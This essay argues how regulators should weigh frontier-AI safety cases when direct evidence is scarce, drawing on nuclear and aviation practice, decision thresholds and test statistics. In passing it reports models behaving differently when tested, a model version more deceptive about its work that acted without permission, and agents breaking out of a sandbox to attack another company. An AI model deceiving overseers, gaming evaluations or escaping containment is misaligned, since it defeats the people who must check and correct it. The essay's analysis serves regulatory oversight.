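# How regulators should judge an AI developer's safety case when direct evidence is scarce

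## What a safety case is and why direct evidence about frontier AI is scarce

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer writes it, usually before a big decision such as releasing a product or starting up a plant, and somebody else decides whether to believe it. Nuclear operators and railways have used safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to apply them to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence.

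Much of the evidence a reviewer would most want about a frontier model doesn't exist. A model that finished training last month has no long accident record, so a good part of its safety case rests on judgement, and the regulator has to work out which judgements to trust.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer that wants to sell access to a new model could argue to a regulator that the model won't help people attack targets such as power grids. It uses an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the model can't do the harmful thing even with every safeguard switched off. The paper describes each danger by attacker, means and target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The model gives "serious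 help" if it lets the non-expert work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next skill level up.

Cut down to that one danger, the case looks roughly like this:

- Top-level claim: the model cannot give a technical non-expert serious help in attacking critical national infrastructure.
  - Sub-claim: it cannot raise the non-expert to apprentice level at finding vulnerabilities.
    - Evidence: on a suite of vulnerability-finding exercises, the model scored below human apprentices.
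    - Warrant: the exercises call for the same skills as the real work, and the evaluators ran them as a real attacker would, so a model that fails here would fail there.
    - Defeater: the evaluators gave the model poor tools, and a patient attacker would get more out of it.
  - Sub-claim: it cannot raise the non-expert to apprentice level at exploiting vulnerabilities (with its own evidence, warrant and defeaters).
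  - Side-claim: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities are the only steps at which the model's help would matter.

The top-level claim is too broad to test directly, so Goemans and colleagues derive testable claims from it in two ways. Decomposition splits a claim into parts that together cover it. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, so that "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model fails capture-the-flag exercises". In these exercises, the solver breaks into a deliberately weakened system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Both methods rely on assumptions the developer has to justify, namely that the parts leave nothing out and that the exercises resemble finding vulnerabilities in real systems. Showing that resemblance takes expert opinion or trials of how people of known skill do on the same exercises.

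The warrant is the reason why a piece of evidence supports the claim drawn from it. In Claims Arguments Evidence, the notation that Goemans and colleagues chose, this linking step is called the "argument", and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes arguments as bridging rules. The step is easy to leave out, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that the template itself omits it. One of the template's claims is that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and only evidence is given for it: the developer will watch for new kinds of attack after release, revise the safety case and respond. That is a reason to expect the developer to catch a new attack early, but the safety case also needs to explain how it supports the claim that the model poses no risk of one.

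A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument or falsify a claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes undercutting defeaters, where the evidence is too thin or doesn't connect to the claim, from rebutting defeaters, where other evidence contradicts the claim. The doubt that evaluators gave the model poor tools is an undercutting defeater. It would be a rebutting defeater if a red team (people whose job is to break the system) used the model to get a novice into a replica control room. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters as engineers search for hazards, and to record the remaining doubts that someone has decided to accept.

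All of this holds only within the stated scope. A developer that sells access over the internet can withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but not once it has published the model for anyone to copy. Goemans and colleagues point out that the safety case then requires much more foresight.

### Where the practice came from

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how they developed as an alternative to the design rules that used to define safety in energy, petrochemicals and transport. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave firms no incentive to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Britain applied safety cases to onshore and offshore petrochemical installations and to rail operators.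 In those industries, as in nuclear power, the regulator has to approve a safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. Bloomfield and Rushby date the insistence on an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the practice of organising that argument into claims and evidence to the 1990s.

In a safety case, the developer argues that its system is safe and the regulator judges the argument, whereas with a checklist the regulator decides what a firm must do and checks whether the firm did it. Saying "We ran the standard tests" is therefore not enough. Buhl and colleagues require the developer to claim an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and the reader starts by assuming that it isn't. For its own work, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adopted the definition in the British defence ministry's Standard 00-56, which asks for a case that is "compelling, comprehensible,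 and valid".

Replacing rules with safety cases has drawbacks. Rules are typically public and short, and inspectors can apply them consistently. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and because the regulator must judge whether it passes, a poor case will sometimes get through. Buhl and colleagues still preferred safety cases for frontier AI, because experts had little confidence in any particular set of rules, developers held most of the knowledge, and there were only a handful of developers. They conceded that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do.

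Parts of that 2024 paper are now out of date. Buhl and colleagues urged developers to start writing safety cases and expected the early ones to argue inability. In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well.) It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, are to review each case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The veto is a real power, but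 these managers work for the firm that wants the run, so the developer both argues the case and judges it. Nuclear licensing avoids this arrangement.

### Direct and indirect evidence

Direct evidence comes from measuring, testing or operating the system under review in conditions close to its intended use. Indirect evidence is anything else used to infer something about that system, such as facts about other systems, results on proxy tasks, theory or expert opinion. In the infrastructure example, the closest thing to direct evidence would be a trial in which non-experts attack a realistic copy of a control system, some with the model and some without. The capture-the-flag score is indirect evidence because it measures the model on a stand-in task. The good record of last year's model is also indirect evidence.

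Directness and strength are different properties. Bloomfield and Rushby judge the weight of evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure that they recommend considering, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

where $p$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Some invented numbers show how it works. Say that a harmless model would fail the exercises 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would fail them only 5% of the time, a failure has a weight of 0.9. If clumsy testing means that a dangerous model would fail them 80% of the time too, the weight drops to about 0.09, and the same reassuring score is worth next to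 nothing.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of evidence from an earlier version. An engineer wants to show that a test oracle (the means of deciding whether a test came out right) is sound, and cites its good record on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed, that record has no bearing, and without further evidence the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby don't advise putting numbers on most of this. "Low", "medium" and "high" are enough, as long as somebody checks whether the evidence still applies.

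### Why direct evidence runs short

Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective on which a model is unacceptable if its yearly chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is one in ten million or higher. Such events are so rare that no operating record could show that a model meets this objective. A year without one would be almost as likely if the true chance were ten thousand times higher. Older industries filled this gap by learning from accidents. In The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, from September 2026, Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation explains that aviation did so, and urges AI developers not to wait for a catastrophe of their own. He is surely right, but a regulator that follows his advice deliberately forgoes the kind of evidence from which aviation learnt most.

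Some claims are about models that don't exist yet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, describes the company delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment (the model reliably acting as its developers intend) from smaller-scale training and evaluations. This seems sensible, but it means that the evidence for starting the large run came from smaller runs, and someone had to judge that their results would hold at full size.

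A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could make evidence from behaviour hard to rely on. By September 2026, OpenAI's own guidelines covered the problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. Tests can miss failures for more ordinary reasons too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and then restored limited access.

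A suite of exercises can also become saturated, meaning that models solve nearly all of it and it no longer distinguishes between them. If the model in the example did this, its developer would know that it was above apprentice level but not by how much, and could no longer make the inability argument. Something similar has happened to that argument in practice, whether or not any particular test is saturated. On 7 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards hold, or that the model won't use those capabilities. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues found no well-established methods for supporting either argument, and in November 2026 OpenAI still wrote that it could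 not fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

Test results also go out of date quickly. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI scrapped the release. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old at the time, yet a reviewer who applied its scores to the new model would have overestimated the new model's alignment. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of expected capability gains from better prompting and tooling, but the buffer doesn't account for a new version being less honest.

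Some claims about frontier AI can be tested directly. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually trying to escape its training sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it trains and tests models. This is about as direct as evidence gets for the claim that the sandboxes can contain them. Feakins and colleagues would add that AI developers look for evidence too late. They argue that engineers can call an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the case. On their reading, many AI safety cases consist mostly of the developer having found nothing wrong at the end.

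### The reviewer's problem

A regulator that refused to count judgement at all could approve no models, including harmless ones, since even the capture-the-flag score depends on someone's judgement that the exercises resemble real attacks. Some people would welcome that result, but a regulator that wants a ban should announce one. If a regulator instead accepted whatever judgement a developer offered, it would approve dangerous and harmless models equally often, and an approval would carry zero weight by the measure above.

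Deferring to experts doesn't solve this problem. AISI noted in 2024 that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe harm is and whether particular safety methods work. There is also no agreed standard to apply. Goemans and colleagues settled for a qualitative threshold of acceptable risk because nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical one, and they admit that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. In a post that Business Today covered in *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* in September 2026, OpenAI asked for international standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", which suggests that such definitions don't yet exist.

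So the regulator has to accept some judgements and reject others. Suppose the developer in the example writes that its security team has long experience and doubts that the model could help anyone attack a grid. This is only an impression, and the regulator has no way to check it. Suppose instead that the developer follows Goemans and colleagues and tests the attacks that need the least skill, reasoning that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This judgement also goes beyond the data, but the developer has stated its reasoning, so a reviewer can test it, for instance by looking for a hard task that the model passes even though it fails the easy ones. Similarly, AISI counts a red team's failure to break a system as evidence only if there are positive reasons to think that the team was capable and had good incentives to try.

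The reviewer should set the standard of proof before reading the case, then find out whether the developer could have obtained the missing evidence. The next step is to examine the judgements that fill the gap, including which are reasoned and which are impressions, how far to trust the experts behind them, and whether each step of the argument holds. The reviewer can state how much confidence the case deserves only after doing all this, with enough independence and access to have done it properly. Finally, the reviewer decides whether to accept the case, attach conditions, ask for more or refuse.

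## Setting the burden and standard of proof before reading the case

Before opening a safety case, the reviewer should write down the decision the case has to support, the burden of proof (who loses if the evidence leaves the matter unsettled), and the standard of proof (how strong the justification must be). In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and has to meet a high standard, so an undecided jury doesn't convict. Under a safety-case regime, the developer carries the burden, and the regulator withholds approval if it is undecided.

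Setting the burden and standard of proof before reading the case helps limit bias. Suppose the model in the power-grid example scored below human apprentices on 18 of 20 vulnerability-finding exercises and beat them on the other two. If the reviewer decided beforehand that any win on realistic control software would defeat the inability argument, they only have to check whether either of those two exercises used such software. Otherwise, they will be thinking about the launch date, the developer's reputation and perhaps a phone call from a minister when they decide how much the two wins matter. A regulator that distrusts the firm could just as easily talk itself into treating two wins as enough to defeat the argument.

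### Matching the standard to the decision

Reviewers cannot judge whether a model is safe without knowing what the developer wants to do with it. In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages for its models: training and testing in sandboxes, practical use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Each review needs different evidence. For example, a filter that blocks 99% of malicious requests from the public matters a great deal for release but hardly at all for a training run, where the public has no access and the concern is what the model does by itself.

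A simple piece of decision theory gives a rough idea of how strong the justification should be. Let $p$ be the probability, on the evidence, that the model is safe in the stated use. Let $H$ be the harm from approving a model that turns out to be unsafe, and $B$ the benefit lost by refusing one that is safe. Approving does better than refusing when $(1-p)H < pB$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

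If wrongly approving a system is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the reviewer needs to be more than 50% confident that the system is safe. If wrongly approving is 19 times worse, the reviewer needs more than 95% confidence, and if it is 999 times worse, more than 99.9%. Regulators can usually ask a developer to come back in two months with better tests. $B$ is then only two months' worth of benefit, so the standard for approving today goes up.

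Reviewers should not claim to derive 99.9% from this formula, because nobody has a credible figure for $H$. But the formula does show that someone who picks $H$ and $B$ after seeing $p$ can justify almost any verdict.

Safety engineers use "criticality" to mean how bad a failure would be, given its severity, how many people it could reach and the chance of controlling it. Irreversibility deserves separate attention because a regulator can't correct the mistake of approving something irreversible. The examples below show how the standard might vary across three decisions about AI models.

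| Decision | Exposure and severity | Can the developer undo it? | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited research access for three months, on the developer's own servers | A few dozen vetted users; serious harm needs one of them to go wrong | Mostly: it can cut access the same day | Stated reasoning with some indirect evidence, working monitoring and an end date |
| Broad release | Anyone, including capable attackers | Partly if it sells access; not at all if it publishes the model | Tests close to real use, and several independent arguments, each tried against a determined attacker |
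| Continued training of a stronger model | No outside users, but an escape could reach anyone, and nobody knows the finished model's abilities | It can stop the run, but perhaps not an escape | Direct evidence that containment holds against the current model, a margin for growth in ability, and stopping rules fixed in advance |

Limited access is a harder case than it looks because it tends to become permanent. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) addresses a similar problem in *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of guidance for its inspectors. An operator sometimes needs to run a plant at higher risk for a while, for instance to fix a fault. ONR accepts this if the operator justifies it, but a short duration is not enough justification on its own. It also tells inspectors to be wary of an operator that keeps extending the period. Regulators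 should be equally wary of a three-month AI research pilot in its fifth renewal.

Nuclear practice is least helpful for deciding whether to continue training. ONR lets the safety case for an early design be "more a statement of future intent", with developed arguments and evidence to follow by the time the plant operates. This is safe because a reactor that exists only on paper contains no fuel. AI development has no equally harmless stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. When OpenAI held back its largest planned run the following month, it in effect put the burden of proof on the case for going ahead.

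### What older regulators ask when evidence is uncertain

British safety law puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually rephrase as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A firm must take a further safety measure unless it can show that the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. It must therefore take the measure even if the sacrifice roughly equals or somewhat exceeds the benefit.

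ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) contains no formula for when disproportion becomes gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which considerations count. For high risks, ONR starts from a factor of 10, which comes from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Suppose a monitoring system would halve the yearly chance of a £10 billion disaster, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That reduction is worth £500,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the developer to buy the system only if it cost no more than that, whereas a factor of 10 raises the limit to £5 million a year.

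For frontier AI, nobody knows the two chances. If both were ten times higher, the developer would have to pay up to £50 million a year for the same system. ONR doesn't always require the calculation. It starts from "relevant good practice", the standards of control it already recognises as satisfying the law, drawn partly from what other firms have done in similar circumstances. It then asks what more the firm could reasonably do. Where good practice is unclear or the possible consequences are severe, both of which are true of frontier AI, the firm has to keep adding measures until the next one would be grossly disproportionate.

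ALARP also changes what a safety case has to prove. Nuclear operators need an "adequate" safety case as a condition of their licence, and ONR expects it to demonstrate that risks are ALARP. Meeting a threshold isn't enough if the operator hasn't used a cheap, effective safeguard. A frontier developer under the same duty would have to explain, for example, why it hadn't adopted a monitoring method that a competitor already uses.

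In 2001, Britain's general workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* that it may ignore likelihood and look only at consequences when those consequences are particularly serious or their likelihood is very uncertain. It saw an overriding need for controls on hazards that may do irreversible damage, perhaps especially when the likelihood of that damage is in considerable doubt. HSE had legal support for this. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risks" in the main safety statute means a possibility of danger, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone was in actual danger.

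ONR's 2026 draft says that the higher the risk, the more rigorous and comprehensive the demonstration of safety should be. Where the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain, the hazard determines how rigorous and comprehensive it should be. The operator has to identify what it doesn't know and offset it with cautious assumptions. ONR also wants a case to contain several independent and diverse arguments, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

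However, overly pessimistic assumptions can reduce safety. ONR gives the example of severe accidents, where such assumptions may lead an operator to conclude that no further measure is worth taking. An AI developer could reason the same way, either by mistake or as an excuse. If it assumes that a skilled attacker gets past every filter, a better filter appears to avert no risk, and the developer can leave it out under the ALARP test. In such cases ONR prefers a best estimate, and checks on whether a small change in the assumptions would make the consequences much worse.

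Some of ONR's standards are numerical. Its 2026 draft treats a site as unacceptably dangerous if the yearly chance of a radiation accident killing 100 or more people is above 1 in 100,000. If the chance is below 1 in 10 million, inspectors check that the estimate is credible and stop pressing for improvements. Buhl and colleagues use the same limit for unacceptable risk from an AI model, but apply it to deadlier events. A nuclear engineer can at least build up an estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has failure rates for the parts of a language model.

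It may be a mistake to want such numbers for misuse at all. ONR doesn't apply its risk framework to security, because numerical estimates don't capture an intelligent adversary's deliberate actions well. It bases security decisions on a qualitative assessment of the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable the targets are, and what a successful attack would do. A novice who uses a model to attack a power grid is also an intelligent adversary, so a developer that quotes a yearly probability for that attack claims more precision than ONR attempts for an attack on a nuclear site.

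### What AI rules require so far

A law can require a developer to publish its reasoning without giving anyone the power to reject it. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes in his survey of US law that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028, and the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord of September 2026. Bills that would require evaluations before deployment, or create ways to suspend dangerous systems, haven't become law. None of the duties Tam lists requires a developer to convince anyone that a system is safe before releasing it.

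Requiring a developer to publish its reasoning is still of some use, because critics can challenge that reasoning and a later regulator can hold the developer to it. But the developer can meet this requirement with a weak argument.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk and is accompanied by a Code of Practice. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how OpenAI's practices line up with the Code and with California's law. Its risk-assessment processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal deployment only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around the company's oversight. So the decision to continue training a stronger model seems to depend mostly on the developer's own rules.

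Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal written mainly for the US federal government, separates publication from rejection more clearly than most proposals do. It recommends that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and it sets a demanding test for those reports that a reviewer could apply now. An outsider should be able to follow most of the reasoning from public information and reach a similar overall conclusion to someone with full access.

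Anthropic is less definite about the power to block a model and offers a menu of options. In one of them, an agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. The violations include missing reports and an evaluator who was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. But if a qualified evaluator with full access honestly reports that it can't tell whether the model is dangerous, no violation has occurred and the model stays on the market. Although the developer carries the burden on paperwork and access, the burden of proof on safety, the most important question, falls on whoever thinks the model is unsafe. Anthropic proposes the restriction to guard against overreach, which is a real danger, but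 a regulator that adopts it should recognise that it reverses the usual rule for safety cases.

The US government had the opposite problem in mid-2026. It had put the burden of proof on developers but hadn't set a standard for meeting it. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who notes that he isn't speaking for OpenAI, argued that a nominally voluntary federal testing programme had become a licensing regime. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be going only to a small set of US companies at the government's request. According to Ball, nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a developer had to show to get a wider release. He predicted that the government would refuse every request for general release until it had a standard.

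OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, so the deadlock wasn't total. Ball's complaint still holds, because a developer can't build a case to an unknown standard and an official can't defend an approval without one. Ball also worried that the government might keep its eventual standard classified. A regulator can publish what the developer has to prove and how strongly, even though some tests have to stay secret because publishing them would show developers what to train for or attackers what to try.

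Developers have started to write rules for themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before frontier training runs continue and published guidelines for its contents. The guidelines require the safety case to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A colleague outside the author's role must look for flaws in the case, assess the risk afresh and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that may invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, plans to pause all affected runs take effect at once.

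These are mostly good rules about the burden of proof. An unanswered alert stops the run, and a single senior manager can also stop it with a veto. The standard of proof is less settled. The manager still needs to know what should make her use the veto, and OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The newsletter writer thezvi thought that the guidelines might not be enough, but that fully implementing them would put the industry far ahead of where it was. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. That body might supply the missing standard, but the firms would then be writing the standard they have to meet.

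By December 2026 OpenAI was proposing something closer to a general rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

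OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on other evaluations but mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI computed its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. This is a serious weakness because a developer that controls the measurement can influence when it has to prove anything. A regulator could fix this by measuring perplexity itself, on text it chooses.

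### How high the bar should be

People arguing about evidence in AI policy often confuse two burdens of proof. People who want rules have to show that there is a danger worth regulating, and developers have to show that a particular model is safe enough. When evidence is scarce, nothing gets regulated if the burden is on the people who want rules, and nothing gets approved if it is on developers.

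Some US officials put the burden of proof on people who wanted rules. A draft executive order leaked in late 2025 dismissed the catastrophic potential of AI as a "purely speculative suspicion", according to Hyperdimensional. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) explains why firmer evidence may come too late. Measuring how far AI could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon would involve finding out which steps it helps with, for which people and by how much. Well-grounded answers may be out of reach until some systems clearly pose the danger, and by then the risk may already be significant. Requiring proof of danger before making any rules can therefore delay them until the danger is already present.

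One objection draws on HSE's observation that regulators often face pressure to act quickly on vivid images of harm, and that rules made for concerns that later fade carry heavy penalties. This is a strong argument against sweeping or permanent rules made in a panic, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to run tests and publish the results. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, that requirement will have wasted some money, but it will also have produced the evidence that showed this.

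Karnofsky wants companies to develop safety rules as they develop products, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. He rejects both waiting for mature evidence before regulating and halting development until there is high assurance of safety, since mature risk management could take decades. His main example is the if-then commitment, in which a company names a capability to test for and the protections it would add if a model had it. He expects early versions to be under-explained and under-justified. He thinks critics should worry less about rigour than about how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves its open questions.

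This advice works for writing a framework but not for approving a model. A company can revise a bad framework later, but if the framework has already let it publish a model that helps people attack power grids, the company can't take the model back. Early, imperfect rules therefore suit limited research access, where mistakes are mostly reversible and people can learn from each one. When a decision is irreversible, a thin justification is a reason to refuse. Karnofsky's two questions still help a reviewer with such decisions, because a developer whose list of open questions never gets shorter is probably not trying to answer them.

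Other people complain that regulators already ask for too much. British nuclear firms have told the government that it can be hard to determine what ALARP requires and to produce evidence for it, according to the government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. There is always something more an operator could do, so one that fears a refusal will keep adding analysis long after it has stopped learning anything. The delay hurts AI developers more, because they earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before a better one appears. Ball also makes a safety argument in *Hyperdimensional*, that nobody can work out good safeguards by thought alone and that improving them takes large-scale use by real people.

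The point about learning is right for everyday safeguards, such as a filter that wrongly blocks a nurse's question about drug doses. It doesn't help with rare catastrophes, because large-scale use could teach us something new about them only if one happened. The complaint about cost is stronger, and ONR partly accepts it. Its inspectors don't press for improvements where a credible estimate puts the risk very low, and it recognises that carrying out too many measures at once can make a plant less safe. It will also sometimes grant permission when an operator hasn't shown that risks are ALARP, if the shortfall is small enough that refusing would be disproportionate.

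ONR keeps this from becoming a loophole by first judging whether the risk is ALARP without considering government policy, the effects on other sites or the operator's record. It considers those matters only if it decides the risk is not ALARP, and it records the two steps separately. An AI regulator under pressure to approve an important model could do the same, recording that the case fell short of the standard and why it approved the model anyway. The next developer would then still face the original standard.

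## Checking whether the missing evidence could be obtained

Once the standard is written down, the reviewer can read the safety case. At some point the developer will run out of data and rely on judgement. In the power-grid example, the developer might write that it believes a model that fails capture-the-flag exercises would also fail against a real control system. Before deciding how much weight to give that judgement, the reviewer should ask why the developer has no measurement to offer instead. The evidence may be impossible to get, it may take too long or cost too much to get, or the developer may not have collected it.

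A developer that says the evidence is unobtainable has to show that no test could settle the claim before the decision. It might do this by calculating how many trials the claim would need, or by pointing out that the system doesn't exist yet. It should also have tested whatever narrower claims it could. The standard of proof stays the same when the evidence can't be obtained, and since the burden is on the developer, it may have to make a weaker claim or ask for more limited permission.

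If the developer objects that a study would cost too much or take too long, the reviewer needs to know how much it would cost, how long it would take, what it could rule out, and whether a smaller study would provide most of the same evidence. The reviewer can then estimate how likely it must be that the model is unsafe for the study to be worth running. Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that a trial costs £5 million, delays a release at a cost of £30 million, and would catch half of all unsafe models, and that releasing an unsafe model would do £10 billion of harm. Ignoring false alarms, the trial is worth running if the chance that the model is unsafe is above 0.7%. A developer that declines to run it is in effect claiming that the chance is lower than that, and should justify that claim.

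If the developer could have collected the evidence but didn't, the reviewer should send the safety case back, even if eminent experts have used their judgement to fill the gap. Developers will rarely say that they could have collected it. A developer that first considers a two-month trial three weeks before launch will say there is no time, so the reviewer should ask when it first knew it would need the trial.

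### An assumption that Boeing could have tested

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that tilted the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing's safety assessment had covered the risk of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, and follow procedures they knew by heart, without needing exceptional skill or strength. It classed the hazard as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

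Boeing did use a flight simulator to test how pilots would respond, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), found that the tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, without the sensor fault that might cause it. In the real flights, that fault also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms. The NTSB compared both fatal flights with an earlier one on which the crew had landed safely despite the same fault. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

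Boeing could have obtained this evidence, apparently without much expense, because it already had the simulator and was running the sessions. It had another opportunity in March 2016, when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, had pilots reassess the hazard in the simulator, and kept the same classification. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel formed after the second crash, concluded that the design assumptions "were not adequately reviewed, updated, or validated" as Boeing gave MCAS more authority.

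Boeing's assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and Boeing used them for all its models. This may be why nobody tested them properly. The resulting "major" classification also lowered the standard of proof Boeing had to meet for the safety of the systems supporting MCAS. NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the report didn't analyse the pilots' actions, so it doesn't establish that a fuller simulation would have prevented the crashes. But a fuller simulation would have tested the assumptions in the conditions where they mattered.

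AI developers make similar assumptions about people. A developer might claim in its safety case that staff will notice when an AI agent misbehaves and stop it in time. If the developer tested this by staging one obvious incident for staff who were expecting it, the reviewer should ask for a test with an unannounced incident on a busy afternoon, among a hundred false alarms.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

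Sometimes a developer has run tests and seen no failures. How much this proves depends mostly on the number of tests. Suppose that each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

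$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, it needs about 46,000. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total to support the claim at 95% confidence. After 20 exercises without a failure, the developer can claim at 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

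Developers can afford 30,000 automated trials for many AI tests. Satisfying the formula's assumptions is harder, starting with the assumption that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer writes 300 harmful requests and has a program reword each of them 100 times. If the model's response depends on the request and hardly at all on the wording, the developer has effectively run 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 100. Most large AI test sets have some of this repetition because testers use it to increase the number of trials.

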